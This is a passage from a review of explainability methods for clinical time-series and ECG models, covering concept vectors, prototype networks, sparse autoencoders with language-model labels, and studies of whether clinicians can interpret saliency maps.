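The linear classifiers recognised the concepts in new series with 87 to 91% accuracy when they used activations from every hour in the window. Presence scores switched from negative to positive when a concept began. For the second label, only the second concept had influence scores clearly different from zero.

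The method can therefore distinguish a relevant concept from an irrelevant one when the two occur independently and affect different variables. Medical concepts rarely meet these conditions. Patients with an infection also tend to have a fever, low blood pressure and more blood tests, and a classifier could use any of these to distinguish them from patients without an infection.

#### Kidney injury on MIMIC-III

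The clinical model predicted acute kidney injury within 48 hours, using records from 47,296 adults, with an AUROC of 0.798. (The main text calls it an LSTM, and the supplement specifies a GRU, a closely related recurrent network.) Mincu and colleagues defined four concepts with simple rules and matched the two groups on characteristics such as age, length of stay and death in hospital. The accuracies below are for vectors built from the last 24 hours before the injury, and the ranges cover the network's three layers:

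| Concept | Concept group | Control group | Accuracy | Influence on predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | Normal kidneys, then moderate injury | No injury | 76–89% | Positive |
| Nephrotoxic drugs | Injury after an anti-inflammatory painkiller | Injury without one | 60–80% | Small and unclear |
| Antibiotics | Injury after an antibiotic | Injury without one | 61–65% | Some |
| Sex | Women with injury | Men with injury | About 50% | – |

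The kidney-injury concept is deliberately circular, since the model predicts kidney injury. It served as a check that the method works on real records. In one patient, the presence score began to rise about 48 hours before the injury.

Vectors built from the moment of injury alone were only about 30% accurate for injured patients at other hours. Part of this drop is an artefact of the test, which counted every hour of an injured patient's stay as "kidney injury", including hours when the kidneys were still healthy.

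The nephrotoxic drugs were NSAIDs, painkillers that can harm the kidneys. Presence scores rose slightly after patients received one, but scores were similar in control patients shortly before their own kidney injury. The vector may therefore have captured approaching kidney injury in general more than the drug's effect. Mincu and colleagues accept that it may not represent NSAIDs properly, and did not know whether the drug had caused any given patient's injury.

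Antibiotics served as a proxy for bacterial infection and therefore for sepsis, another known risk factor. The antibiotics concept did influence the predictions. But in one patient, the presence score rose shortly before the kidney injury rather than when the antibiotics started. Mincu and colleagues conclude that concept vectors are not detectors of single features. The result would also fit a vector that partly tracks how ill the patient is.

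For sex, which was not among the model's inputs, no vector separated the groups better than chance. This does not prove that the model ignores sex, because the researchers may have chosen the wrong time window, the patients may have been too varied, or the network could encode sex in a way that no single direction captures. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes a variant that could find such a pattern by looking for a region of the activation space instead of a direction.

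#### The cost of choosing concepts

A concept vector can only show whether a model uses a concept that someone thought to test. If an ECG model relies on electrical noise from the emergency department's machine, tests for "raised ST segment" and "wide QRS complex" will not reveal it.

The answer also depends on the examples, since a new sample of concept and control examples would give a different vector. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) therefore treats each vector as a random quantity. Mincu and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, because a user can keep changing the rules, window or controls until a concept appears to matter. It would help to fix these choices in advance and to report the concepts that failed, as Mincu and colleagues did for sex.

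Influence scores, like gradient maps, can be close to zero where the output is flat, so a concept that pushed the predicted risk close to 0 or 1 may seem unimportant. Mincu and colleagues therefore suggest using the scores when a patient's risk crosses an alarm threshold. Averages across patients can also hide opposite effects, as they can with saliency maps.

Concept vectors explain the original model without retraining it. They also provide presence and influence scores for each patient, which can show that "infection" raised a patient's risk without a separate local method. Identifying which measurements produced the presence score does require a local method, and Mincu and colleagues suggest combining one with concept vectors. That would not be simple on their data, because the 15 inputs ranked highest by occlusion and the 15 ranked highest by gradients had little in common except creatinine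 and urea, both blood markers of kidney function.

### Prototypes

A prototype network makes predictions by comparing each new case with a small set of typical cases. *Explaining Deep Classification of Time-Series Data with Learned Prototypes* (Gee, Garcia-Olano and colleagues, 2019) adapts an earlier design for images to time series. An encoder compresses a signal x into a shorter list of numbers, f(x). The network compares f(x) with m prototypes, which are learned lists of the same length, and the final layers turn the comparison into class probabilities. A decoder converts the prototypes into signals that a person can look at.

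Training minimises a sum of five terms:

loss = E + λ_R·R + λ₁·R₁ + λ₂·R₂ + λ_pd·PDL

- **E** is the classification error.
- **R** is the difference between each signal and its decoded version. Without this term, the decoded prototypes would mean little.
- **R₁** is the average squared distance from each prototype to the nearest training signal. It makes every prototype resemble a real case.
- **R₂** is the average squared distance from each training signal to the nearest prototype. It ensures that every case has a prototype nearby.
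- **PDL** is a penalty for prototypes that are too similar to each other.

The λs weight the terms. Gee and colleagues added the last term because prototypes can otherwise crowd together or settle on extreme cases. It equals 1/(log D + ε), where D is the average squared distance between a prototype and its closest neighbour, and ε is a small constant. Ignoring ε, the penalty is 0.43 for D = 10 and 0.22 for D = 100, so spreading the prototypes out reduces the loss. But the published formula works only if D is above 1. For D = 0.5 the penalty is −1.44, which would lower the loss when the prototypes are close together.

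#### Slow heartbeats in preterm infants

Gee and colleagues tested the network on 2,111 ECG segments from preterm infants, each 15 seconds long. The classes were a normal heart rate (above 100 beats a minute), mild slowing (80 to 100), and moderate or severe slowing (below 80). The network received each segment as a picture, as a clinician would see it.

With ten prototypes, accuracy was 92.1% without the diversity term, 93.1% at the best of the three strengths tested, and 92.4% and 92.7% at the other two, so the benefit for accuracy is small at best. For pauses in breathing, accuracy rose from 81.4% to 82.3% at the best strength and fell to 77.1% at another.

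Both figures in each comparison come from prototype networks. Gee and colleagues did not train an ordinary network on the same data, so the study does not measure how much accuracy a hospital would lose by switching to a prototype network. They did find that using more prototypes made the network more accurate but added noise to the decoded signals, which were almost perfect when there were few prototypes.

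Some of the prototypes are informative. In one prototype for moderate or severe slowing, the beats gradually move further apart, and in another there is a sudden long pause. A clinician can name this difference, but saliency maps might only highlight the gaps between beats in both cases.

#### What counts as similar

Gee and colleagues argue that explanations built into a model are faithful because they are part of the computation. This is true of the final step, which bases the prediction on how the new signal compares with the prototypes. But the encoder determines which signals are close to each other, and it is as hard to interpret as any other network.

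ECG signals that the network placed close together had QRS complexes of similar shape, even when their heart rates and classes differed. A clinician looking for a slow heartbeat would call two ECGs similar if their rates matched. If the clinician were told that a patient's ECG resembles a prototype with a long pause, they would naturally assume that the two matched because of the pause, when the network might have matched them on the shape of the beats.

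Newer designs make the comparison more concrete. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) uses the most central real ECG in each cluster as a prototype, which avoids artefacts from a decoder. *ProtoSSL* (2026) uses one-second prototypes, so a match points to roughly one heartbeat, but this is too short to show the irregular spacing of beats in atrial fibrillation.

A prototype network replaces the original model, so it cannot explain one that a hospital already uses. It shows which prototypes are closest to each patient, but finding out why they are close still requires a local explanation, such as a saliency map of the distance.

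### Sparse autoencoders

Concept vectors can detect only the concepts a researcher has specified in advance. A sparse autoencoder learns recurring patterns in the model's activations without predefined concepts, and people interpret those patterns afterwards.

Interpreting a network's units one by one seldom works, because a network can represent more patterns than it has units. Suppose a layer with two units represents fever as (1, 0), low blood pressure as (0, 1) and kidney failure as (0.6, 0.8). The first unit is active for both fever and kidney failure, so it has no single meaning. A sparse autoencoder could give each of the three patterns its own dictionary entry. The activations (1.2, 1.6) equal both 2 × kidney failure and 1.2 × fever + 1.6 × low blood pressure. The autoencoder would produce the first description, because it is trained to use few entries.

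In the most common version, the autoencoder computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x contains the activations of the network under study, and z has one number for each dictionary entry. TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one entry, and b and c are learned constants. Training adjusts the weights to make the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to x, while the network under study stays fixed.

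*CADENCE* (Duan, Naik and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a transformer trained on ECGs. The transformer represents each tenth of a second of each lead with 768 numbers, and the autoencoder describes these with a dictionary of 8,192 entries, of which about 128 are active at a time. The researchers then selected the single entry that best indicated each of 16 diagnoses. The average AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.78 for the best single unit of the transformer. Some of this gain may come from having 8,192 candidates rather than 768, since the researchers chose the best ones on the same test data that they used to score them.

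The dictionary also depends on the random starting point of its training. Duan and Qiu (2026), in *ECG-InterpBench*, trained autoencoders on six ECG models from different starting points and paired the most similar entries across runs. The average similarity was only 0.29 to 0.38, where 1 means identical. The spaces the entries covered together overlapped much more, at 0.70 to 0.78. Different runs seem to capture much of the same information but divide it differently, so we should be wary of treating any single entry as the model's concept.

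### Entries with a time and a set of variables

In a hospital record, an ordinary sparse autoencoder describes one event at a time, such as a single creatinine value. A medical problem usually involves several variables over several hours. Yeo and colleagues therefore designed the Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoder (TI-SAE), in which each entry specifies the variables involved and the hours when the pattern is active. It works as follows:

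1. **Arrange the activations.** The program places the original model's internal vectors in a grid of 48 hours by 135 variables (132 for MIMIC-IV).
2. **Compute the strength of each entry.** Each of the 1,280 entries has a direction and weights for at most five variables. Its strength at hour t is the weighted sum of how well those variables' vectors match the direction, with negative totals set to zero.
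3. **Find time windows.** A small network turns each entry's strengths into four bell-shaped windows, the "islands", g(t) = exp(−(t − μ)²/2σ²). With a centre μ of hour 24 and a width σ of 3 hours, g is 1 at hour 24, 0.61 at hour 27 and 0.01 at hour 33.
4. **Keep the strongest windows.** Of the 5,120 candidates, 128 remain for each patient.
5. **Reconstruct the grid** from these windows, using at most three variables per entry. Training reduces the reconstruction error.
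6. **Select what matters for the prediction.** A second network, the selector, gives the most weight to about 64 windows. It learns to reproduce the original prediction from the selected windows and to change it when they are missing.

Each dictionary entry uses the same variables for everyone, but the program computes the time windows separately for each patient. Kidney failure can therefore activate the same entry at hour 5 in one patient and hour 40 in another, which solves the alignment problem that blurs averaged maps.

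One entry combines creatinine, urea and urine output. Patients in whom it was active had about five times the odds of dying, but such odds describe the patients and do not show that the model uses the entry. Another entry combines two measures of blood acidity with a type of insulin, and Yeo and colleagues suspect the insulin is there only because diabetic patients often had both.

#### Faithfulness

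Yeo and colleagues tested TI-SAE on five models: two transformers with the same design, one of them pretrained; HyMaTE, which combines attention with Mamba; BAT, which takes a grid as input; and STraTS, a transformer that takes events as input. The table shows comprehensiveness (AOPC, higher is better), averaged over three prediction tasks on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV.

| Method | Transformer | Pretrained transformer | HyMaTE | BAT | STraTS |
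|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TI-SAE | 0.086 | 0.076 | 0.097 | 0.043 | 0.016 |
| Attention weights | 0.053 | 0.019 | 0.051 | – | 0.016 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.060 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.031 | 0.067 |
| Temporal saliency rescaling | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.062 | 0.037 | 0.071 |
| Dynamask | 0.019 | 0.032 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Random scores | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

TI-SAE's ranking depended on how the researchers removed data. It came first on four of the five models when they replaced each removed value with the patient's nearest value in time, which is arguably the most realistic test. When they deleted the events instead, it came first on two models, by small margins. When they used the variable's median, it came first on one, by 0.099 to 0.098.

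TI-SAE did badly on STraTS under all three kinds of removal. Yeo and colleagues attribute this to a step in STraTS that repeatedly averages vectors, which blurs the differences between variables. Changing that step and retraining the model raised TI-SAE's score for predicting death from 0.015 to 0.044, close to the 0.048 for integrated gradients. Because the change requires retraining, a hospital could not use it to explain the STraTS model it already has.

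Much of TI-SAE's faithfulness comes from its selector, whose training resembles the faithfulness test. With the windows ranked by strength alone, TI-SAE scored below integrated gradients on all five models. The selector also needs a dictionary. For predicting death on MIMIC-III, full TI-SAE scored 0.149, but the selector scored only 0.038 when it worked directly on the transformer's activations. An ordinary sparse autoencoder with an adapted selector reached 0.155 on the same task, so the time windows make the dictionary entries easier to read without making the explanation more faithful.

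#### The model or the patients?

A dictionary entry can describe a pattern in the patients that the model hardly uses. When Yeo and colleagues retrained TI-SAE on the same transformer, about 80% of the matched entries shared at least two of their three main variables. Matched entries from different models did so about as often, at 78 to 88%. Yeo and colleagues conclude that the groupings come largely from the data. The models agreed much less on which entries mattered for predictions, scoring 0.09 to 0.16 on a scale where chance gives about 0.06.

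The dictionary's grouping by organ system comes partly from a penalty the researchers added during training, which pushes each entry towards variables from one system. With the penalty, 92% of entries had at least two main variables from the same system, compared with 37% without it. Removing it raised comprehensiveness from 0.149 to 0.184, so the dictionary trained with the penalty was somewhat less faithful. That loss may be reasonable in exchange for entries that doctors can read, but the grouping is not evidence that the model itself works that way.

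Yeo and colleagues tested whether the entries matter by removing them from the reconstructed activations. Removing the 26 entries that the selector ranked highest changed the predicted probability of death by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.10 when 26 of the selected entries were removed in random order. This supports the selector's ranking, but the test covers only what the dictionary captures. The reconstructions were imperfect (their cosine similarity to the original activations was 0.83 to 0.91), and the dictionary will not show anything the model uses that the reconstructions leave out.

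TI-SAE explains the original model without retraining it. Its dictionary lists patterns that the model represents across patients, but explaining one patient's prediction still requires the selector. This step is local, and the selector can introduce its own errors.

#### Labels from a language model

To turn each list of three variables and some time windows into a concept, Yeo and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, name each entry that was active in more than 1% of patients. They gave the model the entry's main variables, its association with death, and measurements from up to 20 patient stays in which the entry was strongly active or important for the prediction. The model returned a short name, such as "Acute Kidney Injury with Oliguria" (low urine output), and a description.

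Four clinicians, each with at least ten years of experience, rated 30 of these labels from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (accurate and clinically meaningful). Their mean ratings were 4.07, 4.17, 4.20 and 4.40. Of the 120 ratings, 94 were 4 or 5 and none was 1. The clinicians agreed less on individual labels, with kappa ranging from 0.11 to 0.47 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Some low ratings went to labels that were too specific, such as "Cardiogenic Shock" for an entry whose variables could not distinguish between types of shock.

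The labels were rated well, but the clinicians judged them from much the same information the language model had seen. They could tell whether a name suited the variables and patients they were shown, but not whether the model uses the entry in that way. The study also had no control condition, such as labels for random groups of variables, so we don't know how high a fluent but empty label would score.

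A further experiment shows how much the wording matters. Claude wrote a short explanation for each of 50 patients, based either on TI-SAE's top entries or on the top cells from integrated gradients. The four clinicians then compared the two versions. By majority vote, TI-SAE's version was better at identifying clinical concepts for 39 patients and worse for four, with seven ties. A second language model, GPT-4o, made the same comparison and also judged versions with different inputs:

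| Comparison judged by GPT-4o | TI-SAE better | Integrated gradients better | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled entries against cells | 33 | 15 | 2 |
| Entries without labels against cells | 24 | 23 | 3 |
| Labelled entries against cells that Claude had first grouped into concepts | 11 | 39 | 0 |

Without the labels, TI-SAE's advantage disappeared. Integrated gradients, an ordinary saliency method, won easily when Claude could first group the method's cells into concepts. A language model that knows medicine can turn almost any list of measurements into a convincing clinical story, so a preference for the story is weak evidence about the explanation behind it. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge this risk and point out that their labels draw on many patients, while Claude can freely word a summary of one patient's cells.

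Duan and colleagues test labels more strictly by giving a language model only the description of an entry and asking it to predict how active the entry will be on ECGs it has not seen. A vague or wrong label should fail this test even if it sounds plausible. A label that passes describes the entry correctly, but the entry may still have no effect on a diagnosis. To check that, researchers have to remove the entry from the activations and see whether the diagnosis changes.

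## Whether clinicians and other users can interpret highlighted stretches of signal

Being able to interpret a saliency map could mean any of four things. Suppose a model gives a patient a high probability of dangerously raised potassium, and the map highlights the T waves in the chest leads. A clinician might be able to:

1. see where the map points, which is to the T waves in those leads
2. name what is there, such as T waves that are unusually tall and narrow
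3. predict what the model will do on another case, for example that it will give a lower probability if the T waves are just as tall but broad
4. notice when the model is wrong, for example because the patient is a healthy young man, in whom tall T waves are often normal.

A clinician can have one of these abilities without the others. Someone who correctly names the tall, narrow T wave may still wrongly predict the model's output on the next case, because the map does not show whether the model uses the wave's height or its width. A cardiologist may notice the model's error from the patient's age and the rest of the ECG, without help from the map. Some studies measured only whether participants liked a map or trusted the model more after seeing one, and neither is among the four abilities.

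### Preference and trust

The largest of the user studies measured only preference. In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) collected 4,970 answers from 455 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The study covered images, text, audio and ECGs. For each ECG question, participants saw a heartbeat, the type a convolutional network had assigned to it, and two explanations, and chose the better explanation. Three of the four kinds of explanation in the study were maps. The fourth was a set of heartbeats from the training data whose representations in the network's last convolutional layer were most similar to that of the heartbeat shown.

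Participants chose the similar heartbeats in 84.8% of the comparisons that offered them, Grad-CAM++ (a refinement of Grad-CAM) in 42.0%, gradient maps in 40.4% and SHAP in 32.8%.

Participants in the study by Jeyakumar and colleagues could answer without understanding an ECG. The attention-check questions even gave the correct heartbeat type, because the researchers did not expect participants to recognise it. Explanations that show similar heartbeats also look convincing even when the prediction is wrong, since the network that made the prediction selects them. Jeyakumar and colleagues suggest that people disliked maps partly because the maps sometimes highlighted flat stretches instead of the spikes. But a map should highlight a flat stretch if the network detects atrial fibrillation by the missing P wave, so the less popular explanation could be the more faithful one.

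*Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* surveyed 12 cardiologists. They read reports in which a language model had turned SHAP scores for single heartbeats into text, then rated their agreement with five statements. Eleven said the reports increased their trust in the predictions, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. With 12 people, one changed answer moves a result by about eight percentage points. The cardiologists were also rating the language model's writing as much as the SHAP scores behind it, as were the four clinicians who rated the TI-SAE labels.

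Riek, Gokhale and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical usability of deep learning-based saliency maps for occlusion myocardial infarction identification*, asked three clinicians to rate saliency maps for a task doctors know well, recognising a heart attack caused by a blocked artery. The clinicians first judged 100 ECGs from patients with chest pain without the maps, and were about as accurate as the network, with an AUROC of 0.855 against 0.872. They then rated the maps on a scale from −3 to +3, giving an average of 0.96 for clinical relevance and 0.66 for helpfulness.

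The clinicians' confidence in the network's predictions was higher, at 1.71, but the maps may not be the reason. The clinicians had already formed their own opinions, and it is easy to believe a prediction that matches your own diagnosis. A comparison group that saw the predictions without maps would have separated the two effects.

The clinicians could easily see what the maps highlighted, but they remarked that the maps often emphasised leads I and aVL even when other leads showed obvious ST changes. Riek and colleagues think this happened because the network's layers mix information across the 12 leads. If so, a reader can correctly identify the highlighted area and still look at the wrong lead.

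### Naming what the map highlights

Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023), in *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, tested whether physicians could work out from heat maps which features a network was using. They trained a network on part of PTB-XL to tell men from women, and it was right for 74% of the test ECGs. Two physicians then examined Grad-CAM maps laid over ten-second recordings. The researchers picked 15 maps of normal ECGs on which the network was most certain for closer study. The physicians judged these independently, without knowing the patient's sex, and then compared notes.

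Neither physician could find a feature that the maps highlighted consistently. Doctors usually read QRS complexes one at a time, so both expected to see the same part of every complex in red, but most maps did not show this. Their confidence in the network fell. That may have been appropriate, since the network misjudged one ECG in four, but neither their lower confidence nor the cardiologists' higher trust measures how well they understood the maps.

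The sample was very small, and the physicians worked in general practice, internal medicine, diabetes and endocrinology rather than cardiology. The maps were also coarse. The network's last convolutional layer divided the ten seconds into only five positions, so the researchers took the maps from the layer before it. Even these maps may have been too blurred to distinguish one side of an R wave from the other.

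The maps did lead the physicians to one hypothesis, that the network had learned to recognise male patterns and called an ECG female when it found none. About 93% of the women's maps were almost entirely dark blue, the colour for low importance, compared with 60% of the men's. Grad-CAM itself could also be responsible for the dark maps. It sets negative totals to zero, so if every map explained the network's score for "male", evidence for "female" would appear dark blue. Changing the ECGs and rerunning the network could have distinguished these explanations.

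#### The same task with a different result

*Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis* had reported the opposite result two years earlier, when maps from a version of Grad-CAM highlighted the downslope of the R wave. The researchers checked this by blanking one wave at a time and measuring the network's performance in a second population. They did the same for networks that measure intervals, such as the PR interval (from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex).

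| Part of the heartbeat blanked | Accuracy for sex | Average error for the PR interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 2.7 ms |
| P wave | 87.5% | 33.0 ms |
| QRS complex | 62.4% | 40.6 ms |
| T wave | 79.8% | 3.8 ms |

The QRS complex mattered most for predicting sex, as the maps suggested, but blanking the whole complex cannot show that the downslope was the important part. The researchers also fitted a simple model to five measurements of the complex: its duration, and the heights and timings of the R and S waves. This model was right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for duration alone and 89% for the network. Any features the maps helped the researchers identify therefore account for only a small part of the network's accuracy.

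The researchers named the downslope themselves and did not test whether other doctors would name the same feature from the maps.

#### Estimating age

In *Deep neural network-estimated electrocardiographic age as a mortality predictor*, Lima, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) asked doctors an easier question. Their network estimates a patient's age from an ECG, with an average error of about eight years. In the main test group, patients whose "ECG-age" was more than eight years above their real age had a 79% higher death rate than those whose two ages were close, after adjustment for age and sex.

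Three doctors looked at saliency maps for 50 pairs of normal ECGs and described which parts the maps highlighted most often. All three independently mentioned the P and T waves. This shows that doctors can identify the waves that a set of maps highlights, but not that they could tell what about those waves, such as their height, width or shape, makes a heart look old.

Lima and colleagues linked the doctors' answer to low frequencies, because P and T waves rise and fall slowly. Their separate frequency map gave the most weight to 8 to 15 Hz. This doesn't clearly support the link, since programs that detect QRS complexes often filter the signal to roughly the same range.

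### Whether the task makes the difference

Doctors cannot normally tell a patient's sex from an ECG, so the two physicians had no expected answer to compare the maps with. It would be natural to conclude that maps work when doctors already know what to look for and fail when they do not. The results do not divide that way:

| | Maps pointed to a consistent or expected feature | Maps did not |
|---|---|---|
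| Doctors can read the answer from an ECG | Intervals and wave heights | Blocked artery, where maps often favoured leads I and aVL |
| Doctors cannot read it | Sex, from averaged heartbeats; age | Sex, from ten-second recordings |

The successful maps for sex came from median beats, which have only one QRS complex, always in about the same place. Storås and colleagues suggest that median beats might have made their own maps easier to read. This is plausible, but the two studies also differed in the network, its accuracy, the patients and the people reading the maps, and nobody has changed these one at a time.

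Even when the right answer is known, doctors may not be able to pick out the maps that reflect the model. *Evaluating gradient-based explanation methods for neural network ECG analysis using heatmaps* (Storås, Mæland and colleagues, 2025) compared nine methods on a network that predicts intervals and wave heights. Medical experts judged the maps, and the researchers separately altered the input to test which maps highlighted the parts of the signal the network used. The results of the two evaluations differed considerably. Some methods were clearly worse than others, but the best one depended on the measurement.

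The experts' judgements in this study show how plausible the maps look, but they aren't evidence of any of the four abilities. An expert who rejects a map for highlighting the wrong wave may be rejecting a faithful one, because a network can use one wave to locate another. Conversely, a map can highlight a wave that matters little to the network's accuracy. In the table of blanked waves, the PR-interval maps also highlighted the T wave, but blanking it raised the error by only about one millisecond.

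The 2025 study recommends trying several methods to find the most suitable one. That is reasonable if the researcher chooses by altering the input and checking how the model's output changes. But if a doctor chooses the map that looks most sensible, trying nine methods makes it easier to find one that matches the textbook.

So the task does matter, but mainly because it determines whether the reader has anything to check the map against.

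### Predicting what the model will do

Lima and colleagues also tested whether doctors could predict the network's output without seeing any maps. They paired normal ECGs from people of the same age, one with an ECG-age more than eight years above the person's actual age and the other more than eight years below. The three doctors had to say which ECG had the higher ECG-age.

The doctors' majority answers on 134 pairs were not significantly more accurate than chance. They were right 64.4% of the time in the first stage, 62.2% in the second, when the doctors received feedback on their answers, and 45.5% in the third, after the feedback. These figures imply 77 correct answers out of 134, or 57%. With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 66%, so the doctors may have had a slight ability that the study was too small to confirm.

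Lima and colleagues used the maps only for the descriptive exercise, but this test would have been a good way to find out whether the maps were useful. The doctors could have studied the 50 pairs with maps, learned that the network attends to the P and T waves, and then judged new pairs without maps. An increase from 57% to, say, 75% would have shown that they had learned something about the network from the maps.

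A test of this kind exists for time series, but it used neither maps nor medical data. Håvardstun, Ferri and colleagues, in *XAI for Time Series Classification*, recruited 65 students and researchers in informatics to predict the output of three networks. One network classified household electricity use as winter or summer. The others classified pedestrian counts and car charging as weekday or weekend. All participants first saw six prototypes, three from each class. One group saw only these, a second also saw counterfactuals, and a third could additionally edit a series and see how the network's output changed. Each participant then predicted the network's output for ten new series per dataset.

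| Explanation | Electricity | Pedestrians | Car charging | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 65.9% | 79.4% | 65.3% | 70.2% |
| Prototypes and counterfactuals | 61.9% | 81.3% | 54.4% | 65.9% |
| Prototypes, counterfactuals and editing | 60.2% | 76.2% | 55.7% | 64.0% |

More information did not improve the predictions. Håvardstun and colleagues suggest that people who could experiment may have found exceptions to a simple rule and given it up, although it would have worked on most of the test cases. The third group also had more to do but spent no more time on the whole exercise than the others. With only 16 to 24 people per group on each dataset, the differences are too uncertain to show that the extra information did harm.

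The study had no group without explanations. The overall accuracy of 66.7% is better than guessing, but part of it could come from common sense about weekends and seasons.

The most useful result may be the rule that participants mentioned most often, which was that a series in the pedestrian data belongs to one class if it starts with a sharp dip and to the other if it doesn't. Participants correctly predicted the network's output on this dataset 79% of the time. The rule specifies a shape, its position and the output it is linked to, whereas a saliency map shows only the position.

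### Noticing when the model is wrong

The fourth ability, spotting the network's errors, matters most for patient safety, and none of these studies measured it for maps. Storås and colleagues made their 2023 maps only from ECGs that the network had classified correctly, so the physicians had no errors to find. The network did misclassify some of Riek and colleagues' 100 ECGs, but ratings averaged across all 100 cannot show whether the clinicians rated the maps lower when the network was wrong.

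*Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* warns that doctors may accept a wrong classification because it comes with an appealing graphic. Suppose a network is right in 80 cases out of 100, and a clinician without maps accepts 70% of both its right and wrong answers, which is 56 correct answers and 14 wrong ones. If maps raise both acceptance rates to 85%, the clinician accepts 68 correct answers and 17 wrong ones. A survey would show that trust had increased, but the clinician is no better at recognising errors and now accepts three more of them. A helpful map would lead the clinician to accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones.

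*From signal to bedside* (Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman, 2026) proposes a trial that would settle this question. Researchers would randomly assign clinicians to see predictions alone or predictions with explanations, then compare how accurate the clinicians' diagnoses are, how well their confidence matches their accuracy, and how often they overrule a wrong prediction. The letter, a response to the Utrecht comparison of 12 saliency methods, describes the effect of ECG maps on clinical decisions as largely unexplored.

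Such a trial would need many wrong predictions. A network that is right 95% of the time makes only about five errors in 100 ECGs, too few to compare two groups of doctors. The researchers would have to include a higher proportion of errors than occurs in practice, and perhaps some deliberately misleading maps, to find out whether doctors look at the signal or just at the colours.

### Segments instead of single points

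Some of the difficulty may come from the display. *UniCoMTE* (2025) points out that SHAP scores for an ECG cover thousands of points, so users have to choose their own cut-off and then work out which parts of the trace remain. Two readers with different cut-offs could see different explanations in the same map. Scoring whole segments removes much of this work.

Tran, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *InteDisUX*, designed a segment method that they call user-centric:

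1. Cut the series into short segments of equal length. Calculate integrated gradients for every point and add up the scores in each segment.
2. Consider merging each pair of neighbouring segments. For each possible merger, calculate two gains. One is the increase in the average distance between neighbouring segments, so that each differs more from those beside it. The other is the increase in a faithfulness score, which is the fall in the probability of the true class when the most important segment runs backwards.
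3. Make the merger with the largest gain in distance, provided that neither gain is negative. Repeat until no merger qualifies.

The number of segments can therefore differ between series. Tran and colleagues tested InteDisUX on 12 datasets with five types of network, against three LIME-based segment methods. InteDisUX had the highest faithfulness score on every dataset. On ECG200, a set of single heartbeats, reversing InteDisUX's top segment lowered the probability of the true class by 0.67 on average, compared with 0.18 for the competing method LIMESegment. LIMESegment was more robust on that dataset, but InteDisUX was more robust on eight of the 12.

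The faithfulness result is partly guaranteed, because the method chooses its segments using the same score that measures faithfulness. Reversal also misses constant abnormalities, as Dynamask can. A steady low blood pressure is the same backwards, so its score is zero even if it determined the prediction. Adding up scores can hide evidence too. Four neighbouring points with scores of 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.5 add up to zero, the same as a segment that had no effect on the prediction.

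Tran and colleagues did not test the method on people. They argue that segments suit users because research in psychology and philosophy suggests that people prefer simple, informative explanations. That research is a reason to expect users to like segments, and perhaps to find the important stretch faster, but it is not evidence that users would name, predict or notice anything better.

*GRAIL* (2026) divides a heartbeat into the P wave, QRS complex, T wave and flat background, and calculates how much each contributes to the model's output. Because these regions already have medical names, the reader no longer needs to recognise the highlighted wave.

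*From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* collected expert feedback on its counterfactual ECGs, which is the closest thing to user evidence on simpler displays. The experts considered a plain mark of "important" or "not important" sufficient for everyday practice, and more user-friendly than detailed scores. For research, they saw value in confidence scores and weights for each lead. They also said that some unexpected highlights drew their attention to subtle features they might have missed. These are opinions, but a study could test the last one by counting the abnormalities that doctors find with and without the highlights.

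Colour can help untrained people read an ECG when it has a fixed meaning. *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (2026) cites a 2020 experiment by Alahmadi and colleagues in which colouring the trace enabled lay people to detect a prolonged QT interval (the time from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave) regardless of heart rate. The colours of a saliency map instead show importance to a network, so the reader has to guess which property of the signal was important.

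### What clinicians ask for

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. During interviews lasting 45 to 60 minutes, the intensive-care clinicians were asked to imagine an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about, and the emergency clinicians a patient who seemed well but whom a model had ranked as high-risk.

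A saliency map could meet some of the clinicians' requests. They wanted to know which variables had driven the prediction so they could compare the basis for the prediction with their own reasoning. Those in intensive care also wanted to see the change in the patient's condition that had led to the alarm. A good map could show which variables mattered and when, but saliency methods often identify only the time correctly.

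Clinicians also asked for information that highlighting does not provide. The Toronto clinicians wanted to know how certain the model was and what it had not taken into account, such as part of the patient's history. The physicians in the 2023 heat-map study asked for the predicted probabilities and what the training data contained. The Toronto clinicians also wanted explanations that would help them decide what to do next. Highlighting age, for example, does not help with that decision if the next step is the same for patients of every age, even if age is important to the model.

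The Toronto clinicians did not want to see similar past patients during urgent work, although lay people overwhelmingly preferred this format for ECGs. The clinicians thought such examples could be useful in diagnosis, where there is more time, but pointed out that two patients with the same outcome may have reached it in very different ways. Tonekaboni and colleagues also advise against counterfactuals when there is very little time to act, because counterfactuals add to the mental load.

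The clinicians expected to see which variables matter across the whole population as well as for the individual patient. They cared about accuracy figures when first adopting a tool, but they said that continued use would depend on whether it kept being right about their own patients, and a saliency map can't replace that experience.

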